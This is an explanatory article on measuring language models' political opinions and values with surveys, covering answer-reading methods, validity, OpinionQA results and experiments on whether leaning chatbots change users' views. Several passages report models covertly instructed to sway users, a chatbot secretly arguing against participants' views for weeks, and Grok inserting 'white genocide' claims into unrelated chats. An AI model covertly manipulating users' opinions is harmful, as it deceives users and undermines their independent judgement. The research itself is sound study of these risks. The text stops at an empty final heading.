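# Surveying language models for values and opinions: what it reveals about bias and what it cannot show

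## What does it mean to survey a language model?

Surveying a language model means giving it questions from an opinion poll, political quiz or value questionnaire and recording its answers. A language model is a program that developers have trained to continue text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models with further training to act as assistants. The practice spread quickly once such assistants reached the public. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a literature search from February 2024 that found twelve articles that had given language models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz. The earliest dated from January 2023.

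Questionnaires are appealing for this purpose because they supply ready-made questions on contested subjects, many with records of how thousands of people answered. But a model arrives at its answer differently than a person does.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model repeatedly assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It learns to do this in pre-training by predicting how books, news articles, code and forum conversations continue (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). To get an assistant's reply, developers format the input as a dialogue and let the model continue the assistant's turn.

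In detail, the model computes a raw score zᵢ for each token i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. T is the "temperature", which the researcher can usually set. Near zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and higher settings make it more likely to pick others. If "agree" has a probability of 0.7 and "disagree" 0.3, about three in ten new conversations will produce "disagree", so a single reply may be a poor guide. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) set it to 0.7 and drew five replies to each question.

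Post-training, the stage after pre-training, shifts the probabilities. Developers give the model sample dialogues to imitate and then reinforce the kinds of reply they prefer. This can change the model's opinions as well as its style. Bhatia and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-3B, on two public collections of sample dialogues and tracked its stance on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic collection meant to teach general instruction-following, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a stance supporting immigration by 0.15.

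Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in known proportions. When the models answered reworded versions of the training questions without reasoning first, they leaned towards the larger group more strongly than the training mixture did. The lean was weaker but still present on questions the training had not covered. A survey score therefore describes one version of a model, and the next round of post-training may change it.

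### Two ways of reading the answer

A researcher can read the probabilities before the model has written anything, or read what it writes.

Suppose an item (one question or statement in a questionnaire) has four options, A to D. The researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:" and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. Say the letters get 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives an opinion distribution of 50, 25, 19 and 6 per cent, without sampling any replies. The researcher can also use the wording of the options instead of the letters. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the distribution for Google's PaLM-62b on an item about the importance of family had most of its weight on "very important".

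A model may spread its probability for one answer over several spellings, or favour whichever option comes first. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that asked models whether a human or an AI had written a German text, dealt with both problems by summing over spellings and averaging over the two orders of the options. Researchers must also decide whether to let reasoning models write out their working before they answer. That study closed the reasoning section while it was still empty, so that the next word had to be the answer. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, let the model reason and took the first token afterwards. The two methods can give different probabilities. With commercial models, the probability of an answer may be unavailable. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returned only the twenty most likely tokens.

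Reading the text avoids that difficulty and also captures hedges and refusals, which letter probabilities miss. Simple software can search a reply for a phrase such as "3) Agree". For free-text answers, researchers usually have a second model sort the replies. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and checked its labels against human ones on 200 replies from two models. The labels matched on 99 per cent of one model's replies and on all of the other's.

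The two readings, first-token probabilities and written replies, can contradict each other. In a review of the field, *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite mismatch rates that sometimes exceed 50 per cent in two small models, Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B. One reason is that a model may open its reply with "My answer is" or a disclaimer, so the probability that it starts with a given answer letter describes a reply it was unlikely to give. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight reading methods by having models predict how individual people had answered political surveys. For the 2017 German election, restricting the model to valid options scored 0.24 higher, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, than reading first-token probabilities. That gap came from the reading method alone. But the study tested how well models imitate people,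 and the best method for that may not be the best for finding a model's own leanings.

### The questionnaires

Most work on opinions uses US polls, especially Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?* describes a panel of more than 10,000 adults whom Pew selects at random from across the United States and recruits by post. Pew weights their answers to match the population on age, education, party and other characteristics. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset from these polls, OpinionQA, which turned the polls into a standard test for models.

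The World Values Survey does something similar across countries. It has run in waves since 1981. The Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* reports that it covers over 120 countries, with an eighth wave planned for 2024 to 2026. More than 450,000 people have answered questions on subjects from trust in others to immigration and gender equality, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*.

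The Political Compass Test is a quiz of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", on the Political Compass website. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each statement, but there is no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The site added the social axis because it considers "left" and "right" useful for economics but misleading for social attitudes. Critics have questioned the test's theoretical grounding. The test also suits models badly because many of them do not take sides. Ten of the twelve articles that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used a forced choice, a prompt that made the model pick one of the four options.

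Psychologists' value questionnaires measure something more general than opinions. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) presents four, with 21 to 57 items each. They measure ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and the newest version can split these into nineteen. In three of the four, respondents read descriptions of a person ("It is important to her to have a good time", for hedonism) and rate how similar they are to that person, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the oldest, they rate abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth".

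Researchers often give models Big Five personality inventories alongside the value scales. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* lists the five traits as extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. It has 60 short items, such as "Is polite, courteous to others", and the copy at UC San Diego has five response options with a neutral one in the middle. The 300-item version of a longer inventory, the IPIP-NEO, appears in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) and has 60 items for each trait.

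### What makes a score mean something

Extraversion and conservatism are constructs, which are things a test is meant to measure but cannot observe directly. The construct in a driving test is safe driving, but the examiner sees only half an hour of driving. The test is reliable if the same candidate would get the same result on another day or from another examiner. It is valid if the result reflects how safely the person drives, and it has predictive validity if those who pass go on to have fewer accidents than those who fail would have had. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a driving test that graded only parking could give consistent results and still pass dangerous drivers.

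Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the same point about tests of ability. A model's score on a particular set of mathematics problems matters mainly as evidence of whether it can do mathematics, which is the construct being tested. Inferring the construct from the score is harder for opinions, because there is no answer key.

Psychologists have partial checks on whether a questionnaire measures a trait, and *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applies them to models. It tests reliability by checking whether items on the same trait give consistent results. For validity, extraversion on one inventory should correlate strongly with extraversion on a second (convergent validity) and much less with agreeableness on that second inventory (discriminant validity). The study required an average gap of at least 0.40 between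 the two kinds of correlation. These checks only compare questionnaire answers with other questionnaire answers, so a model could pass them even if its scores did not predict anything about its behavior. Good results with people also do not carry over to models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *Large language models and surveys*, warns that findings can be brittle if a survey is not a valid instrument for models.

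### Three meanings of "bias"

Bias is a tilt relative to some reference, and authors do not always name theirs.

The most common reference point is a population, such as US adults. A model is biased in this sense if its opinion distribution is far from the population's. Liu and colleagues compare the model with two groups instead. They count the questions on which the model's answer matches the majority answer of group 1 (n₁) or of group 2 (n₂) and compute n₁/(n₁ + n₂). A score of 0.5 means the model is equally close to both groups.

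Other authors use "bias" to mean one-sidedness, where a model argues for one side of a disputed question when it could have set out both. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the four Political Compass answer options without forcing a choice, then examined 100 of the replies that picked none. The model argued both sides in 63 per cent of these replies and only one side in 22 per cent.

A model can satisfy one of these two senses without satisfying the other. If 70 per cent of people in a country want a certain tax raised, a model that agrees in 70 per cent of its replies matches the population exactly, yet most people who ask it will hear only the case for raising it. A model that always sets out both cases is even-handed but resembles hardly anyone in the country.

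Bias can also mean unequal treatment of groups, as when a model gives a trade unionist and a business owner different answers to the same question about a tax. *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) tests something close to this. It collected 156,240 replies to the Political Compass statements from six models. For most of the replies, the model was told to answer as a person of a certain age, gender, class, nationality or politics. Naming a gender or class significantly shifted the scores of almost all the models, but naming an age or country did not. *LLM Tropes* treats such shifts as a sign of bias. But telling a model to answer as someone else invites a different answer, so the shifts are better evidence of how models portray groups than of how they treat users who belong to them.

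### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a model picks "agree" for the Political Compass statement "the freer the market, the freer the people". An author might conclude any of the following.

1. *The model gave this answer.* A record of the exchange, with the model's version and settings, is enough.
2. *It tends to give this answer to this question.* Now the question has to be put many times, in different words and with the options in different orders. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when Röttger and colleagues asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view".
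3. *It shows the same lean in other settings.* No number of repetitions of a quiz item can establish this. The evidence has to come from the other settings themselves, such as essays, summaries or advice on a tax bill.
4. *It has a value system*, meaning a set of priorities that stays much the same across situations and guides behaviour. A model could lean the same way on markets in every setting because of something in its training data about markets. What is needed here is evidence that its priorities hold together, that they settle cases where two of them conflict, and that they forecast choices in situations nobody has tested yet.

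Schwartz's theory shows how much the last claim requires. It arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as achievement and benevolence, on opposite sides. It also treats values as holding across situations, so the questionnaires leave out any context.

Published work does not always use "value" so strictly. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of supporting, opposing or staying neutral across five replies to each of 50 questions. This average is good evidence of a tendency on that topic in conversation, but it falls well short of showing a value system. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, tied to the test setting, over "global" claims about the model as a whole.

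Out of the same caution, many researchers avoid writing that a model *has* values. Röttger and colleagues write of values "manifested in" models, and others prefer "reflected" or "represented", because "has" suggests a human-like mind, encourages misplaced trust, and fits badly with answers that change far more easily than a person's. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, adopt a definition on which an attitude requires an agent who does the evaluating, and they treat the model as that agent. Marks and colleagues distinguish the model from the Assistant, the character whose responses it generates. They find it sensible to attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but risky to attribute them to the model. If they are right, a chatbot's answers to a questionnaire describe the Assistant, and the same model could answer quite differently as another character.

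## Why look for a model's opinions at all?

A questionnaire may describe only the Assistant character, but that is the character people talk to. The case for surveying it rests on four claims: models lean one way on contested questions, the lean reaches the people who use them, it changes what some of those people think or decide, and developers can correct it if someone finds it early. The third claim is the hardest to establish.

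### Models lean, and some people consult them

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, took 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 US voters, and told models to answer as a voter would. They placed the voters and 41 models on one left-right scale, and every model fell on the Democratic side. These averages hide large differences between issues. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare and immigration but strongly conservative on policing. Models can also favor a candidate. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had 18 models vote 100 times each between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and 16 of them chose Biden every time.

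How many people this reaches depends on which uses are counted. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, found that 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. The margin of error was 2.9 points, and the pollsters described these users as "few".

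Counts of conversations give much smaller numbers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for almost the same week, when about 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. These figures are compatible with the poll's, because the poll counts everyone who asked a chatbot about even one ballot measure, though that may be one conversation among perhaps hundreds on other subjects. The poll also counts people who only planned to ask. On a broader definition that includes public policy and social issues, politics came up in 5.75 per cent of the Claude conversations.

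A lean can also reach people who never ask a political question, for instance through software that helps them write.

### Does a leaning model change minds?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to favour one side. People with the assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

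The participants then answered a survey. Among those with the favourable assistant, 45 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted attitudes by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), which is usually considered a small effect. The fastest writers were the most affected, so some people probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But the assistants also affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of the same kind of tool, offers a possible mechanism but does not call its findings strictly causal. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas the opinionated assistant had suggested.

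Unlike Jakesch and colleagues, Potter and colleagues did not give their models an opinion or tell them to persuade anyone. They recruited 935 registered US voters, of whom 695 had five exchanges about Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude-3-Opus, Llama-3-70B or GPT-4-Turbo. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. Before and after, each voter divided 100 points between the two candidates. Among those who had talked to a model, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. When the researchers counted each person as a vote for whichever candidate had more points, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead changed more than the average share because a small change in points is enough to turn an undecided person into a Biden voter.

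Compared with the control group, the conversations raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. It is less clear that the models' lean caused this. The effect was smallest for Llama-3, which wrote the most pro-Biden replies, and largest for GPT-4, which wrote the least pro-Biden ones. The three estimates are too close to rank with confidence, but they provide no evidence that a stronger lean persuades more. Some Trump supporters who talked with an openly pro-Biden model liked Biden less afterward.

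In most later experiments, researchers again told the model which side to take. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model moved, on average, 5.7 per cent of the money away from education and 5.5 per cent towards veterans. Opinions on obscure political topics also shifted, though not in every group. On topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal model raised support no more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral model had already moved people that way. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 83 people, 59 per cent changed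 their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent after talking to a balanced one.

Models can be very persuasive when researchers explicitly tell them to be. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. The best strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. Most of that advantage seems to come from writing faster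 and at greater length, because a model restricted to human typing speed and message length only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

These experiments show what a model can do when instructed. Aldahoul and colleagues also tested what models do when they aren't told to argue a side. In their experiment, 1,523 people had three-minute chats with models about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers picked the models whose survey answers were furthest to the left or right, then told some to argue for that side and others only to stay on the topic. The models told to argue shifted people's positions by 10.6 percentage points more than the others, which had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). The odds ratio between the two groups was 3.36, where 1 means no effect. For the models told only to stay on the topic, the researchers estimated an odds ratio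 between 0.82 and 1.17. That range rules out a large shift but not one as small as Potter and colleagues reported.

Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change its users' opinions outside a survey. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The effect was 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical ballot, and was not distinguishable from zero on that measure. At the end, a single openly persuasive conversation moved the opinions of participants who had used the ordinary version by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

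Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is also a weak form of argument. Even for people who did see a mention, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings to raise the subject were no more persuaded.

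There is little evidence on how long a chatbot's effect on people's opinions lasts. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants were paid to talk to a chatbot that praised social media, and the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 in three weeks. In both cases the researchers had told the model which side to take. Potter and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation, as did Aldahoul and colleagues, who expect the effect of a single chat to fade within days or weeks, as the effects of campaign advertising usually do. It is not known whether daily use would renew the effect.

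A model's own lean, without instructions to persuade, probably moves people slightly if at all, which is a weaker effect than many papers on model bias assume. Models' opinions are still worth checking for two reasons. First, many people put similar questions to the same few models, so even a slight push would be in the same direction for all of them, and Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Second, a single hidden instruction can be enough to make a harmless model persuasive. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That change was obvious, but a subtler one might go unnoticed unless someone checks regularly.

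### Why not wait for complaints?

Users are bad at noticing bias. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 10 per cent of people whose assistant shared their view noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30 per cent of those it contradicted. Complaints would therefore come mostly from people who disagreed with the model, and would be a poor measure of how far it leaned. Potter and colleagues saw the same pattern, with 42 Biden supporters remarking that the model had mostly agreed with them, compared with six Trump supporters.

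Some bias also shows only when someone compares many replies. If a model adds caveats to one party's policies but not the other's, a reader may have no fair objection to any single reply.

A survey avoids both problems and costs little. Putting 46 questions to 43 models takes fewer than 2,000 one-word answers, while Velez and colleagues needed three months and thousands of paid participants to study one chatbot and one policy. Researchers can also repeat the survey whenever a developer releases a new version, which matters because even releases with the same name can differ. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two releases of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved people's opinions. That difference is in persuasiveness rather than lean, but post-training can change both.

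Surveys ask every model the same questions, so the results can be compared across models and with recorded human answers. Aldahoul and colleagues found that roughly half of all the positions their models took, counted by issue, were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Collecting complaints about models would not produce these figures, which are useful in practice now that the US government asks for political neutrality in the models it buys.

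### What a developer can do about a lean

The simplest response to a model's bias is to tell people about it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view that most economists hold, then had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with it. Some participants first read that the model was biased. In the strongest version of the warning, they also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from the party they opposed. Believing that the model was politically biased made people harder to persuade. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, people who noticed the bias were persuaded as much as those who did not, but they weren't randomly assigned to notice it, so the warning experiment is better evidence. Because ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus, however,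 the warning also made people discount advice that was probably sound.

The alternative is to change the model. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) aimed to detect and remove what they call covert political bias, which is unequal treatment of matching topics from the two sides of politics. For example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular laws and movements.

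Their test uses 50 such pairs, among them socialism and capitalism, and Obama and Reagan. For each pair, the model argues for and against both subjects. A second model then acts as judge and produces two scores:

- *Sentiment consistency.* The judge reads the two replies together and rates how far they differ in tone and framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and unrepresentative examples.
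- *Helpfulness consistency.* The judge rates each reply separately for whether it does what the user asked.

Each score detects a failure that the other can miss. A model that hedges everything treats both sides alike but helps nobody. A model that enthusiastically argues whatever it is asked to is helpful, but each reply may be slanted. The second score's name is misleading because the score averages helpfulness across the two sides without comparing them. A model gets 50 per cent whether it helps one side fully and refuses the other or half-helps both.

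For training, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scores well. They took Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and about 1,000 prompts, half for each goal. On the helpfulness prompts, the reward simply rises as the reply becomes more useful. The framing prompts need a definition of balance, so for every topic the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write one left-leaning and one right-leaning reply to serve as anchors. The judge places each new reply y on a scale from 1 (like the left anchor) to 5 (like the right one), and the reward is

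r(y) = r_bias(b) × r_help(h)

where b is the position on that scale and h is a rating of helpfulness from 0 to 2. The first factor is highest at b = 3, midway between the anchors. Since the factors multiply, a broken or useless reply earns nothing however balanced it is, and the model cannot win by saying as little as possible.

Training raised sentiment consistency from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the larger commercial models tested, scored 47.4 and 87.6 per cent. The trained model also improved on a public set of paired political requests with quite different wording, where the share of pairs it treated alike rose from 82 to 98 per cent. A written instruction to be even-handed worked less well. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's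 own instruction of this kind, framing became more balanced but helpfulness fell by about as much.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce a known slant with few resources, but weaker evidence that they can make a model neutral. "Balanced" here means halfway between two texts that Gemini wrote, so if one text is more extreme than the other, the error carries over to the trained model. The midpoint also may not be the view most people hold. All the topics come from US or Western politics, and each test is a single exchange, so the tests would miss a slant that emerges over a long conversation. They also scored only the model's text and did not measure whether readers end up less influenced by it.

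### The objection that a quiz answer harms nobody

Phan and colleagues found the bias they report by comparing pieces of writing. They argue that tests placing a model on a left-right axis miss covert bias, since a model could give centrist answers to every item and still criticise one religion at length while excusing the other. This strengthens an older objection to surveying models, which is that hardly anyone asks a chatbot to agree or disagree with 62 statements, so a tilted answer to one of them harms nobody. The objection is correct but incomplete. A questionnaire can be worth running, but only if its answers reflect what users actually receive.

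There is some evidence that models lean the same way in ordinary use as they do in surveys. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT, put the users' questions to five newer models, and had three other models judge the replies. Most replies were neutral. Among the rest, liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for every model, and the gap ranged from 7.1% of all replies for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5% for Mistral Large 3. However, the judges agreed with each other only modestly.

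The survey results matched the models' replies to real users less well in the details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the three most conservative models in the voter survey, yet its replies to real users leaned further left than Grok's. Aldahoul and colleagues say the results matched in direction but not issue by issue. On this evidence, a survey can suggest which way models lean as a group, but it is a poor basis for advising users which model to choose.

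The same gap makes their persuasion experiment hard to interpret. They chose models for each topic by the positions the models took in the survey, but without instructions, those models did not change participants' views. Perhaps the models' lean showed in the conversations and participants ignored it, or perhaps it never showed in three minutes of ordinary chat and the survey had measured a lean that participants did not encounter.

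## How do survey answers become a measure of bias, and what have they shown?

Aldahoul and colleagues used a voter survey to place each model on a scale from left to right. Another approach is to find which people a model's answers resemble. This doesn't require deciding beforehand what counts as left, and it also works for questions that have little to do with party politics. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this that later studies have adapted.

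### From answers to a score

To build OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 of Pew's American Trends Panel polls, on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. Pew records respondents' age, income, religion and other characteristics, so the researchers could calculate how each of 60 groups answered. They then gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

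For each question, the researchers calculated the model's opinion distribution from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. They left out the letter for "Refused" and compared refusals separately, because refusing is not a position on a scale. The models trained to avoid taking sides still rarely refused, in some cases 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

The next step is to measure how far the model's distribution is from the human one. Most poll options have an order, which the measure has to take into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". The 1-Wasserstein distance (WD) accounts for this by numbering the options from 1 to N and finding the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Each movement is the share moved multiplied by the number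 of places, so moving a share of 0.1 by two places adds 0.2 to the total.

WD can be at most N − 1, which happens when the model puts everything on the first option and people put everything on the last. Santurkar and colleagues divide by this maximum, subtract the result from 1, and average over all the questions in a set Q. They call the score alignment:

A = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − WD/(N − 1)]

A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical on every question. Here is an invented question with four options, and three invented models:

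| | A | B | C | D | WD | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Reversed model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Model that always picks A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Evenly spread model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |

With ordered options, the quick way to find WD is to compare running totals. After options A, B and C, the people's totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the reversed model's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.0, so alignment is 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.67. A model that reverses the public's opinions therefore gets the same score as one that always gives the public's favourite answer, and a model that answers as if it were picking letters at random scores higher than both.

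A raw score of 0.67 or 0.83 is hard to interpret on its own, so Santurkar and colleagues compared the models' scores with those the same formula gives for pairs of human groups, such as Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The score also depends on how researchers obtain the model's answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used World Values Survey questions from five countries and found that the usual method can make models look more or less like people than they are, depending on the set-up.

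### What OpinionQA found in 2023

All 60 human groups had answers closer to the US public's overall distribution than any of the nine models did. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The result that attracted the most attention was about post-training on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of a model's replies. The table shows the alignment scores Santurkar and colleagues reported for two OpenAI models, one with only pre-training and one also trained on human feedback.

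| Group | davinci (pre-training only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The older model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and the newer one to liberals and people on high incomes. People often summarise this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, which is right about the ranking. But the newer model was further from every group in the table, including liberals. Its distance from very conservative people grew about twice as much as its distance from liberals (0.111 against 0.053).

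One reason is that text-davinci-003, much like the invented model that always picks A, gave a single option a probability above 0.99 on most questions. It chose approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, so its answers varied less than those of real Democrats.

The two models also differ in more than human feedback, so the table cannot isolate its effect. AI21's model with similar training showed no such shift, which suggests the details of the training matter, possibly including who gives the feedback. OpenAI had reported that the people rating replies for a related model were mostly young and had college degrees, and almost none were over 65. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly, as they did widowed people and those who often attend religious services. The raters' ages and the poor match with older people may be connected, but OpenAI has not published who rated replies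 for the models it sold.

The models' leanings also varied by topic. Text-davinci-003 and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, were liberal overall but closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues measured this variation by finding the group each model most resembled overall and counting the topics on which that group was still the closest. For text-davinci-003, this was 57.5 per cent of topics, averaged over traits such as income, religion and ideology, so a single label like "liberal" would have misdescribed the model on many subjects.

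The researchers told models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved a little closer to those of the group they were imitating, but the improvement was similar for nearly all groups, so the groups that models had matched poorly before were still matched worse than the rest.

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe that helps developers find groups their model represents badly, and warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimise. A model that matched a racist group perfectly would score well for that group, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. As the invented example shows, a developer could also sometimes raise the score by making a model answer at random. Santurkar and colleagues also left open whether leanings in multiple-choice answers would carry over to conversation.

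### Which country's opinions?

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked, and compared its distribution of answers with that of respondents in each country.

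Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each of two distributions is from the average of the two. Unlike WD, it does not depend on the order of the options, so scores from the two studies are not comparable. For example, if everyone in a country answers "agree strongly", a model that always answers "agree" gets the same score as one that always answers "disagree strongly".

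When the prompt mentioned no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Most of its pre-training text was in English, and the people who gave feedback were mainly North American. But the model's answer to a particular question could still be far from American opinion. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

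The researchers then tried two ways of making the model reflect other countries. The first was to ask how someone from a given country would respond. On average, this made the model's answers most similar to that country's, but it also produced caricatures. About 31 per cent of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. When asked to answer as a Russian would, the model gave that option a probability of 73.9 per cent, and its explanation was that Russians hold traditional family values. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 per cent, although 42.1 per cent of Russians choose it.

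The second way was to translate the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but this did not make the model answer like speakers of those languages. When asked in Russian, it still answered more like Americans and Canadians than like Russians. One Turkish question asked whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model answered in Turkish that people should be free to say such things, while 57 per cent of people in Turkey say the government should be able to stop them. When the researchers asked in English how a Turk would answer, the model chose the majority view. Its training had evidently taught it something about Turkish opinion, but asking in Turkish was not enough to make it answer accordingly.

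Newer models have similar problems. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* gave 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, in 13 combinations of language and country. Mentioning a country often changed the answers a lot, but did not always move them closer to the answers of people who live there. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* that a model's moral judgements varied with the language of the question, but these variations did not match the differences between countries.

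### Fifty thousand Europeans

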